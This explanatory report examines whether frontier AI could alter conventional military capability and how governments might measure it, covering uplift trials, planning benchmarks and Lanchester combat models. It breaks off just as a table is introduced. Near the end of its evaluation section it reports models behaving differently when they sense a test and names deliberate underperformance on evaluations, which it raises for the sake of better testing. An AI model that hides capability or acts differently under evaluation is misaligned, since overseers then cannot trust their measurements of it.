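# Whether frontier AI could change conventional military capability, and how governments should assess it

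## What counts as conventional military capability, and where AI enters it

Conventional military capability is what armed forces can do without nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It includes fighting with infantry, ships, aircraft and missiles, as well as supporting work such as finding the enemy, supplying forces, repairing vehicles and directing operations from a headquarters. General-purpose AI models that can write software, summarize documents and draft plans have begun to do parts of this supporting work. The question for governments is whether these models could change conventional capability enough to alter what a force could achieve against an opponent, and how to find out.

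Military writers also use "conventional" to describe war between the regular forces of states, as opposed to the irregular war that insurgents and proxies wage. *AI and Irregular Warfare* (2019), an article on the US defence commentary site War on the Rocks, used the word in that sense and predicted that AI would transform war between states far more than irregular war. The definition above depends on the weapons, not on who uses them, so a militia with rifles, mortars and hobby drones has conventional military capability, though a limited one.

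Cyber operations are a borderline case. In November 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, announced TRAINS, a US interagency taskforce that tests AI models for national security risks. The announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists "conventional military capabilities" as a separate domain from cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and nuclear and biological security. Under this division, an AI model that helps someone break into a bank is a cybersecurity matter. Cyber operations count as conventional military capability only where they support fighting on land, at sea or in the air, as when an attacker blinds an air-defence radar minutes before a strike.

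Conventional capability is harder to separate from nuclear capability. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. A navy that could find submarines would gain a conventional capability, but the gravest consequence would be nuclear, because several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that an enemy cannot locate them. An evaluator who sorts by weapon would classify the sensor as conventional but should still consult nuclear analysts.

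### Frontier AI and narrow AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Narrow AI means a system built for one task, such as recognising vehicles in images or flying an aircraft. Pruet and colleagues associate frontier AI with planning, reasoning and coordination, and narrow AI with image recognition and the last phase of targeting. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, from August 2026, contrasts narrow systems, which stay fixed, with generative models, which keep changing. A defence ministry can therefore keep relying on one test of a fixed system, but the version of a frontier model that a unit uses next year may not be the one that passed.

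Claims about "AI in war" often fail to distinguish narrow AI from frontier AI. A 2019 War on the Rocks article stated that AI was already helping the US military to analyse the world in which it fights. Its leading example was Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that applied AI to surveillance sensors, particularly full-motion video. The claim was reasonable, but it rested wholly on narrow AI. Software that sifts video cannot draft a supply plan, and its success in 2019 was not evidence that a language model would help a headquarters.

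By 2026 the name Maven also covered the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US commands use to combine intelligence and manage targets. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, a frontier model from Anthropic, through this system in Operation Epic Fury, a US strike campaign. A sentence such as "Maven speeds up targeting" may therefore describe image recognition, ordinary database software, a frontier model, or some mixture.

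*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This well-known comparison does not measure what frontier AI adds, because the demonstration took place several years ago and the difference also reflects two decades of other changes in computing and staff practice. To measure what frontier AI adds, an evaluator needs to find the uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the best tools they already had.

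General systems are also taking over functions that used to need specialised ones, according to Pruet and colleagues, so a product's label is not enough to establish which kind of system performed a task. An evaluator has to check this in each case.

### Four routes into military work

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the US research institute RAND, offers a framework of four contests between opponents that AI could tilt: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command and control (how commanders direct forces, and how information and orders pass between levels), and cyber offence against cyber defence. Within a single force, AI can contribute in at least four ways: insight, autonomy, the management of many systems, and decision support.

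**Insight** is the use of AI to learn what is happening. An analyst's software might combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted radio traffic to infer that an armoured battalion has left its barracks. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the RAND report, AI can be expected to make military forces easier to find because it can quickly combine data from many sensors.

**Autonomy** lets a machine keep operating without a person steering it. For example, a drone can fly on to the area its operator chose after enemy jamming cuts its radio link. Narrow AI can do this, so a frontier model may not be involved.

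**Managing many systems** is a different problem from flying any one of them. If a commander has two hundred decoys, some physical and some electronic, software can decide which to switch on, when to move real vehicles through gaps in satellite coverage, and what false radio traffic to send. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND report, describes such a scheme, which the RAND team calls "fog of war machines".

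**Decision support** covers tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers, as the AI policy institute IAPS defines them in its memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. A staff planning a river crossing might ask such a tool for several courses of action (candidate plans for the commander to choose from), with the fuel and bridging equipment each requires.

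Frontier models apply most clearly to decision support and to the parts of insight that involve reading. The Pentagon has been deploying them in these areas. In August 2026, it added a version of ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform for document-heavy planning and logistics work, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*. It is less clear how far general models will come to run drones or swarms.

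The four routes leave out research. Pruet and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether AI will speed up science that bears on the use of force. Denser batteries, for instance, would let uncrewed vehicles and aircraft operate for longer. Such an effect would reach armies as new equipment, perhaps years later, so an evaluator who only watched officers use a chatbot would miss it. The effect would also be hard to establish. The OpenAI team concedes that there are very few measurements of AI's impact on science.

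### Three levels at which an effect can appear

An AI model can improve performance on a task, such as writing a plan or identifying a vehicle. It can improve the effectiveness of a unit, meaning how well a battalion, ship's company or headquarters does its whole job. Or it can shift the military balance, meaning how two opponents' forces compare in a given conflict after each has adapted to the other. Most confusion about evidence comes from treating a result at one of these levels as a result at another.

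A 2025 planning trial at Nellis Air Force Base is a clear example of a task result. War on the Rocks reports that an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of its output counted as viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. It also reports that the trial was a two-week sprint, that a single vendor had cleaned and reorganised the data before it began, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" which experienced planners still had to finish.

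Even if these numbers are accurate, the headquarters may barely speed up. If a staff needs six hours (an invented figure) to turn a new mission into orders and spends 19 minutes of that drafting options, cutting the drafting to one minute saves 18 of 360 minutes, or 5 percent. Improving a task helps the unit in proportion to how much that task was holding it back. The viability figure could matter more than the speed, because a staff that starts from an unworkable plan has to start again, but only a test of the whole planning cycle would show whether it does.

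Other problems could also reduce the gain from AI. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations, and a staff that relies on a model in a distant data centre would lose it when the link fails. Teams also take time to adapt to a new tool. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, points out that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time, and warns against expecting AI to fit smoothly into such teams. War on the Rocks observes that a headquarters that uses AI to cut personnel can disperse and hide more easily, but may also cope less well with the stresses of combat.

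Whether AI that improves a unit also shifts the military balance depends on the enemy. If both sides acquire the same planning tool and use it equally well, every headquarters works faster but neither side gains an advantage. An opponent can also attack the tool. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate military AI. Such attacks do more damage as forces come to rely on these systems. A unit that depends on software for targeting and then loses it could be worse off than one that never had it.

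An effect does not always shrink as it moves up from one level to the next. Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" structures, which are moves that look attractive until one reasons far enough ahead. Suppose an army shifts its supplies to a nearer port. This helps through the next five decisions but is ruinous at the sixth, when the enemy closes the harbour. An army that plans five decisions ahead would fall into this trap, and an enemy that plans six ahead could set it. A small gain in planning depth could therefore have a large effect on a campaign. The argument is theoretical, and it depends on planners knowing enough about the enemy to plan usefully six decisions ahead.

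There is less evidence about AI's effects at the higher levels of warfare. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the British government, noted that much research on military AI had dealt with the tactical level, and listed "deep uncertainty" about the technology's effects among its most important findings. A favourable military balance also does not guarantee a political victory. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even a country whose military AI matched human ability in every area would remain exposed to its adversary's nuclear weapons.

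### Whose capability

A government has to think about three users of the same model, and the same test result can mean something different for each.

A government assessing its own forces needs to know whether units perform better with the model than without it, and reliably enough to plan around. It can test this directly on its own staffs, using its own data. Trained officers already have good software, so their performance without the model is high, and even an excellent model may provide only modest uplift.

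A government assessing a rival state has to compare the rival's capability with its own, and must do so largely from outside. The United States' main rival is China, which the US intelligence community's March 2026 threat assessment called the most capable competitor in AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and argues that such a lead means little when armed forces take years to absorb the technology. A former intelligence official told the outlet that once models are "good enough", speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than model quality. Comparing models is therefore a poor way to assess a rival's forces. Adoption capacity, a military's ability to pay for a technology and reorganise itself to use it, is at least as important and harder to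 observe.

For a non-state group, the threshold question is whether a model could supply expertise the group lacks altogether. An insurgent band has no planning staff for AI to speed up, so its baseline may be close to zero and its uplift very large, even though its total capability stays small compared with an army's. The same RAND study for the British government lists among its concerns that non-state actors could gain asymmetric capabilities, which offset a stronger opponent's advantages, and so undermine the supremacy of state militaries. Who can develop such capabilities depends largely on cost. Pruet and colleagues reason that if militarily decisive AI requires far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could build it, but if the barriers are very low, small groups could develop destabilising capabilities too.

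### The case for a material effect, and the case against

The case for a material effect begins with generality. A frontier model can work in every section of a headquarters at once, and improvements to the model reach all of them together. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose advances have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their examples are the marine chronometer, which was made for merchant shipping but let European navies reach shores that had been safe from them, and the telegraph, which let governments command in near-real time. On this view, AI would similarly improve planning and coordination, letting a force decide faster than its enemy and direct more uncrewed systems than it has operators for. It would also speed up research, giving the force better equipment. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) goes much further, predicting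 that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements, and that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose.

Sceptics argue that armies usually need other things more than they need better thinking. Commanders lack information that the enemy is hiding, and a better model cannot analyse data that nobody has collected. They also lack ammunition, trained crews and time, which a language model cannot produce. Armed forces absorb new tools slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than on the technology. Opponents meanwhile buy the same models, jam communications links and poison data. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a foresight study that looked at how adversaries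 might counter military AI, concluded that the technology does not generate "shock and awe" by itself. Sceptics can therefore accept every task-level result and still expect the balance between two opponents to stay roughly the same once both have adapted.

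## The capabilities evaluators would examine, and how to measure what AI adds

Whether a frontier model matters to an armed force depends on how much it helps with particular jobs, so an evaluator must first choose the jobs. The official US list, on NIST's TRAINS page (updated in May 2026), does not divide conventional military capabilities into sub-areas, so the six areas below come from the research literature. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, names intelligence analysis and operational planning among the tasks where frontier models could give decisive advantages. RAND's four contests add uncrewed systems and the struggle between hiding and finding, and OpenAI's paper adds research on new equipment. The sixth area, logistics, is already one of the Pentagon's uses for ChatGPT.

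In each area, an evaluator has to set a task, find out how well people do it without the model, choose a measure, and decide, before testing the model, what result would count as material. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo from an AI evaluation organisation, advises US agencies to write down the results they expect before testing models for deceptive behaviour. The same advice applies to capability tests, because an evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can make almost any result look large or small.

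### Intelligence analysis and target identification

The task is to work out what a set of images, signals and reports shows, such as which vehicles are present and which unit they belong to. Trained analysts using their existing recognition software set a high baseline. Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, notes that learning to tell military vehicles apart in radar images may take an analyst months of training and years of practice. The paper also describes a vision-language model that identified fine details of targets with 98 percent accuracy after extra training on that one job. Such a specialised model is narrow AI, so its accuracy is part of the baseline a frontier model would have to beat.

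A fair measure combines the share of real targets that analysts find with the number of false alarms. It should count errors involving civilians and protected sites separately, since a good average can hide them. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes simulations by the evaluation firm Vals in which models marked ambulances and a school as military targets. The number of targets a headquarters produces per day is a poor measure. War on the Rocks reports that the tempo of Operation Epic Fury was more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, but this compares two different wars.

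AI would make a material difference to an army if it helped experienced analysts find clearly more real targets with no more false alarms, even when some of the images showed decoys. It would make a material difference to a militia if it helped a person with a few days' practice match a trained analyst.

### Operational planning

A planning test gives a staff the documents it would receive in a crisis and asks for an analysis of the problem or for courses of action. Grading is hard because no single answer is correct. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI and its partner Data Machines, handles this by grading each answer against many small pass/fail requirements. It has 1,257 of them across ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents. Some requirements cover judgements a brief must contain and others cover specific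 errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, so an incomplete plan scores differently from a dangerously wrong one.

Even with such a checklist, experts disagree. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Evaluators should therefore use several graders and not tell them which plans had AI help.

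The baseline for measuring what AI adds is a staff working without AI but with the same documents, deadline and planning software. MA-Bench has no human baseline because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief. It can therefore rank models but cannot show how much they would add to a staff's work. The Nellis trial compared AI tools with people, but not on equal terms. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, compares the best machine solutions with typical human performance. The people may also have been at a disadvantage, because Air Force training does not typically cover the kind of scenario used, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

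Speed and quality need separate measures. In an earlier trial in the same series, machines generated 30 times more options than human teams but were only as accurate, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. AI's effect would be material if it helped a whole staff produce workable plans markedly more often by the same deadline, or if it let a much smaller staff produce plans of the same quality.

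### Control of uncrewed systems

The task here is to direct several drones or vehicles through a mission, in simulation or on a test range, including a period when jamming cuts the radio link. The baseline has to include the autonomous software that forces already have, so that a frontier model gets no credit for matching it. The Atlantic Council's *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare* describes Ukrainian quadcopters that kept operating using built-in sensors and pre-programmed decisions after Russian jammers disabled their links.

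A frontier model could help during the mission by turning a commander's instructions into tasks for many vehicles. It could also help months earlier by assisting the programmers who write the control software, which evaluators would miss if they only watched operators. Anthropic forbids this second kind of help. Its rules of 8 October 2026 bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement, or to weaponise drones, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

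For operators, evaluators would measure how many vehicles one person can direct at a fixed rate of mission success, and how often that person has to step in. For programmers, they would measure how long it takes to produce software that passes an independent test. If AI let an operator supervise twenty vehicles instead of four (invented figures) without more accidents or losses, that would matter to a force with plenty of drones and few operators, but much less to one that is short of drones.

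### Logistics and maintenance

The measures suggested for maintenance and supply are not established practice. Suitable tasks would be diagnosing a fault from a vehicle's repair records or reorganising fuel deliveries after a port closes. Mechanics already have manuals and experienced colleagues, and supply planners have software that calculates efficient routes. A language model may add little to those calculations but more to the related reading and paperwork.

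Armed forces can measure success here with figures they already collect, such as the share of vehicles fit for use, the hours each repair takes and the number of units that run short. In peacetime, they can also give the model to randomly chosen workshops and compare them with the rest. In an invented example, raising the share of usable vehicles in a fleet of 200 from 70 to 75 percent would give commanders ten more vehicles. The gain would be material if it lasted through a loss of network connection and a shortage of spare parts. The evaluator should record the worst shortage as well as the average one. CNAS warns that an imperfect logistics algorithm may merely waste effort, while one that consistently pursues the wrong goal is more likely to create systematic vulnerabilities.

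### Deception and electronic warfare

A model could help a force deceive an opponent about the force's location or intentions, and could help analysts detect an opponent's deception. In electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, a force faces the related problem of managing its own signals while an enemy interferes with them. Henley gives "electromagnetic battle management problems" as an example of what the Air Force's AI tools might address.

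Evaluators should test military deception against an opposing team of analysts, because deception works only if an opponent believes it, and a fixed set of questions cannot test that well. They should measure how often the analysts reach the wrong conclusion and how long they stick to it, then compare the results with what specialist officers achieve against the same team using their current tools. In a second round, the analysts should have the same model and know what to expect. An effect that persists in that round could alter the military balance, but evaluators should report the results of both rounds because an effect that disappears could still be enough to win an opening battle.

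### Weapons engineering and production

This area covers design, testing and factory production, and evaluators would look for which stage a model shortens. For a state's arms industry, the baseline is professional engineers with modern simulation software. Reasonable measures, again as proposals, are the time and cost of reaching a design that independent reviewers accept, and later the factory's output and the share of products it rejects. For a non-state group, the baseline is people without engineering training, and the measure is whether they can finish the work at all.

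Testing novices on real weapons would be dangerous, so evaluators need a proxy, a harmless task that calls for similar skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), an MIT paper on measuring how far AI helps people cause harm, proposes using a proxy only if it predicts performance on other, similar tasks. The suggested minimum is an R² of 0.25 on new data, meaning that the proxy accounts for a quarter of the variation in results. A proxy that only just met that standard would still leave a good deal of doubt.

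For a state, AI's effect would be material if it saved a lot of time at the stage that holds up production. Faster design work changes little if the factory is waiting for parts. For a non-state group, the effect would be material if AI let the group make a working product that it could not otherwise have made, even if the process remained slow.

### Calculating uplift

With a task, a baseline and a measure in place, the calculation is simple:

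*Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate at baseline*

In a hypothetical trial, 80 planners work on the same problem. Evaluators randomly assign 40 of them to use their usual tools and 40 to use those tools plus a frontier model. Graders accept 12 plans from the first group (30 percent) and 20 from the second (50 percent), so the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points.

Chance could account for some of that difference. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary between repeated trials, is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 40), or about 0.107. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −1 to 41 points. The data are therefore compatible with a model that makes no difference and with one that more than doubles the success rate. The trial does not establish either that AI improves planning by 20 points or that it has no effect.

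The trial was too small. If the true uplift were 20 points, a trial of this size would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 95 percent, the level Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would take about 150 planners in each group. Few armed forces can spare 300 planners for an experiment. Fewer would be needed if each planner solved several problems, some with the model and some without, because differences in skill between planners would then matter less.

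Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio, dividing performance with the model by performance without it, which gives about 1.7 in the example. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters most when the baseline is low. A rise from 1 to 5 percent is a fivefold uplift but a gain of only 4 percentage points. An army deciding whether to buy a planning tool should care about the percentage points, because they show how many more plans will work. An analyst worried about an insurgent group may learn more from the ratio. If nobody in the baseline group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

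Evaluators also have to decide whether it is worse to miss a real effect or to report a false one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse, and accept the usual 5 percent risk of mistaking chance for an effect. They also want a researcher who claims that a model is harmless to show that any effect lies within limits set beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a much stricter limit of 0.5 percent for new claims about what AI causes. The stricter limit suits a ministry about to reorganise its headquarters around a model, which should demand strong proof that the model helps, while a ministry watching for a new threat should use the 5 percent standard and act on weaker signs.

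Published claims about uplift are hard to compare because organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that RAND researchers apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful uses by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The last usage involves no human baseline.

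*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording in detail how people use AI at each step, instead of running formal hypothesis tests. Its researchers tried out a test procedure on volunteers and concluded that uplift was too poorly defined for such tests. Detailed records are valuable, especially when an armed force has only a few specialists to observe. But without a comparison group, evaluators cannot tell whether the specialists would have done just as well with their old tools.

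### What makes a test informative

Trials should include both experts and novices, because AI can help them to very different degrees. Skill also changes during a study. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people checked facts with and without AI. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent as they gained practice, after which AI help no longer improved their accuracy and some forms of it reduced it. A planning trial that used officers new to the problem could likewise find a benefit from AI that would disappear within months.

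Testing the model alone also helps. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people with their usual tools, people with the model, and the model by itself. If the model does best alone, its users are making its results worse, and better user training or more automation could produce a larger effect than the trial recorded.

The questions have to be new to the model, since a model trained on them may be recalling the answers. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, is a useful precedent. CAISSI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and was called CAISI until autumn 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, and Scale keeps them private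 so that developers cannot train on them. Roughly 30 frontier models typically answered about half correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly.

A military version of DualChem could use the same method, with officers writing the questions and the government keeping them secret. MA-Bench also began with unpublished material, but its scenarios and grading rules are now public, so later models may have trained on them. The military version of DualChem would still measure only what models know, not how much better an officer performs with a model than with the tools officers already have.

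Questions also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many benchmark tasks no longer show differences between models, and that recent gains are mostly on the hardest tasks. Evaluators would need to regularly add difficult questions to a military question bank.

Evaluators also need to try hard to draw out what a model can do, by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Whelan and Frant (2026), in *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, tested whether three models took account of women in conflict scenarios. The average score was 0.65 out of 1 when the instructions named the affected groups, and 0.08 when they used the sparse format of real field reports. Whelan and Frant work for a group that campaigns on this issue, and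 naming the groups partly reveals the answer, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on the prompt. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making, likewise reports that real deployment constraints severely compromise models' tactical decisions. A government therefore needs a best-effort test to estimate what a determined rival could achieve, and a test under field conditions to estimate what its own units will get.

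Commercial safeguards can also distort the results. On MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine briefs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, and the researchers graded the fragments as they stood. That is a fair way to measure the commercial product's performance, but it understates what the model could do for a military customer with a different agreement, or for anyone who could remove the filter. To measure those capabilities, evaluators need a version without the safeguards.

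Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. CNAS reports that on some tests for misbehaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. This evidence is about misbehaviour, not capability, and a model could recognise a planning exercise as a test and still do its best. But Apollo Research lists deliberate underperformance among the behaviours that evaluators should look for, and warns that failing to find it does not prove its absence. It recommends testing first in controlled conditions and then in realistic, low-stakes settings. Evaluators would have reason to investigate a large gap between a model's test results and its performance in ordinary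 staff work.

### A randomised trial, and why it was hard to read

The fullest public test of uplift comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the trial, 77 people could use frontier models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted five hands-on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

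The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) succeeded, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of very roughly −10 to 7. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval for the difference makes a large gain in the number of successful novices unlikely, but the interval for the ratio leaves open the possibility that models more than double a small chance of success, which could matter for a rare and catastrophic harm.

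The trial's results were hard to interpret because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Military evaluators could avoid this by first running a pilot large enough to estimate how often people succeed without the model.

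Hong and colleagues learned more by tracking partial progress. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that its success rate was about 1.4 times that of the group without them. That estimate is weak evidence, because the researchers devised the analysis afterwards and the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect. A maintenance or engineering trial should still record each step, because a model that helps beginners past early obstacles may matter even if few of them finish within the study.

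The trial also shows how hard it is to keep the two groups distinct. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. New models also came out partway through the trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using the same model version throughout a study. This gives a cleaner result, but the model may be out of date by publication.

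*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based trial with models from the same period, reached a very different result. It gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The study was smaller and its design looser, since some participants had experience of evaluating models and a few found test questions online. But the type of task probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked for answers on a screen, while Hong and colleagues asked for physical results, and participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Intelligence analysis and planning are more like the tasks in Zhang's study, while repairing vehicles and running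 a production line are more like those in Hong's. A government should therefore not assume that uplift in one of the six areas will carry over to another.

Both trials used models from 2025, so neither measures what the models of late 2026 can add. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, estimating each new model's uplift from its scores, and running a new trial when the estimate crosses a set limit. This requires a stable link between scores and uplift, which looks doubtful for physical work because the models in Hong's trial were already strong on biology benchmarks and still gave novices no significant gain on the main measure.

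## What models of combat predict

Trials can measure how much a frontier model helps people with a task, but they cannot reproduce a war between two armed forces that both have such models. Analysts therefore estimate effects on the military balance with mathematical models of how opposing forces wear each other down. The January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues applies this approach to AI in the four contests it examines.

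Burdette and colleagues assume that both sides have advanced AI, that physics still limits what sensors and vehicles can do, and that the changes arrive over 10 to 20 years. Their report therefore concerns the balance between two equipped opponents. It does not measure uplift, and it is less useful to a government that wants to know what would happen if one side gained advanced AI several years before the other. According to ScienceBlog, the report examines what happens to warfare once human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck. It does not assess whether the models of 2026 have removed that bottleneck.

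### Quantity against quality

In the report's best-known example, which ScienceBlog recounts, an air force with 950 autonomous fighters defeats one with 300 more expensive fighters that are each nine times as lethal. The result follows from the Lanchester square law, a model of aimed-fire combat from the First World War in which fighting strength grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to individual quality.

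The law comes from two equations. Let Q be the number of high-quality aircraft still flying and M the number of cheap ones. Each high-quality aircraft destroys q enemies per hour, and each cheap one destroys m. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

*dM/dt = −qQ*

*dQ/dt = −mM*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dM/dQ = qQ/(mM), or mM dM = qQ dQ. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the numbers are M₀ and Q₀, to any later moment gives:

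*m(M₀² − M²) = q(Q₀² − Q²)*

This means that mM² − qQ² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, some cheap aircraft survive after the last high-quality one is shot down. If it is negative, the high-quality force wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its individual quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

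With m set to 1 and q to 9, the 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the 950 have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The larger force wins, losing about 646 aircraft and keeping about 304 (the square root of the difference in strength). The margin can be as narrow as one aircraft. Two hundred aircraft that are four times as lethal have a strength of 160,000, the same as 400 ordinary ones, so those forces would draw. With 401 aircraft, the ordinary force has a strength of 160,801 and wins with about 28 left.

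The figure of nine comes from 1945. ScienceBlog reports that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, an advantage that three times as many P-51Ds could cancel because 3² = 9. The RAND team suggests that nine is about the largest advantage any side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent. The example's result depends heavily on this limit. If the 300 fighters were eleven times as lethal, they would win with about 89 left. A comparison of two Second World War aircraft is weak evidence for a limit on fighters that carry long-range missiles.

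Loss ratios can also mislead evaluators about quality. ScienceBlog describes the better fighter as one that kills nine enemies for every one it loses, but in the equations this holds only while the sides have equal numbers. In the battle between 300 and 950, the better side loses all 300 of its aircraft and destroys 646, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1, so an analyst who took quality directly from these losses would badly underestimate the better aircraft.

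### What the numbers cost

Weapons may become easier to buy in large numbers, and two terms describe why. The political scientist Michael Horowitz coined "precise mass" for cheap weapons, such as one-way attack drones, with the accuracy that only expensive cruise missiles used to have. "Affordable mass" refers to the low cost of fielding many such systems. The report's example is a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. One Chinese J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, costs as much as 4.71 of these robotic fighters.

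If both sides spend the same amount, the robotic fighters outnumber the J-20s by 4.71 to 1. To break even, each J-20 would have to be 4.71², or about 22, times as good as a robot, far above the suggested ceiling of nine. Three robots per J-20 would cancel a 9-to-1 quality advantage, and together they cost about 64 percent as much as the J-20. ScienceBlog notes that the side relying on numbers used to have to spend more in total than its opponent, but on these figures it could spend less.

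The saving comes from leaving out the pilot. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or ejection seat, and its owner can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly to keep a pilot in practice. Cheaper aircraft would go against a long trend. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 1979 study by the Pentagon official Norman Augustine, who found that the unit cost of new fighters had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. With a fixed budget, a tenfold rise in price cuts the fleet to a tenth of its size, and under the square law each new aircraft would have to be a hundred times as good to compensate.

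Putting an aircraft into battle costs more than the aircraft itself. Suppose every aircraft on either side also needs missiles and ground equipment worth as much as one robot (an invented figure). A J-20 then costs as much as 5.71 robots did before, and a robot costs twice its original price, so equal spending buys only 2.9 robots per J-20. The break-even quality advantage drops from 22 to about 8, so a J-20 nine times as good as a robot would win. An evaluator should therefore compare the full cost of combat-ready aircraft, including pilot training for the J-20s and extra launch sites for the robots.

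### How far the result depends on the square law

The square law applies when every aircraft can fire at any enemy. Lanchester's linear law describes combat in which numbers help less, such as a series of one-on-one duels or unaimed fire into an area, where a larger force presents more targets to hit. With unaimed fire, each side's rate of loss is proportional to both sides' numbers multiplied together (dM/dt = −qQM and dQ/dt = −mMQ). The same steps as before show that mM − qQ stays constant, so fighting strength is quality multiplied by numbers rather than by numbers squared.

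Under the linear law, the 300 fighters have a strength of 2,700 against their opponents' 950, and win easily. The table shows the results of three battles under both laws. In the third, both sides spend the same amount on aircraft.

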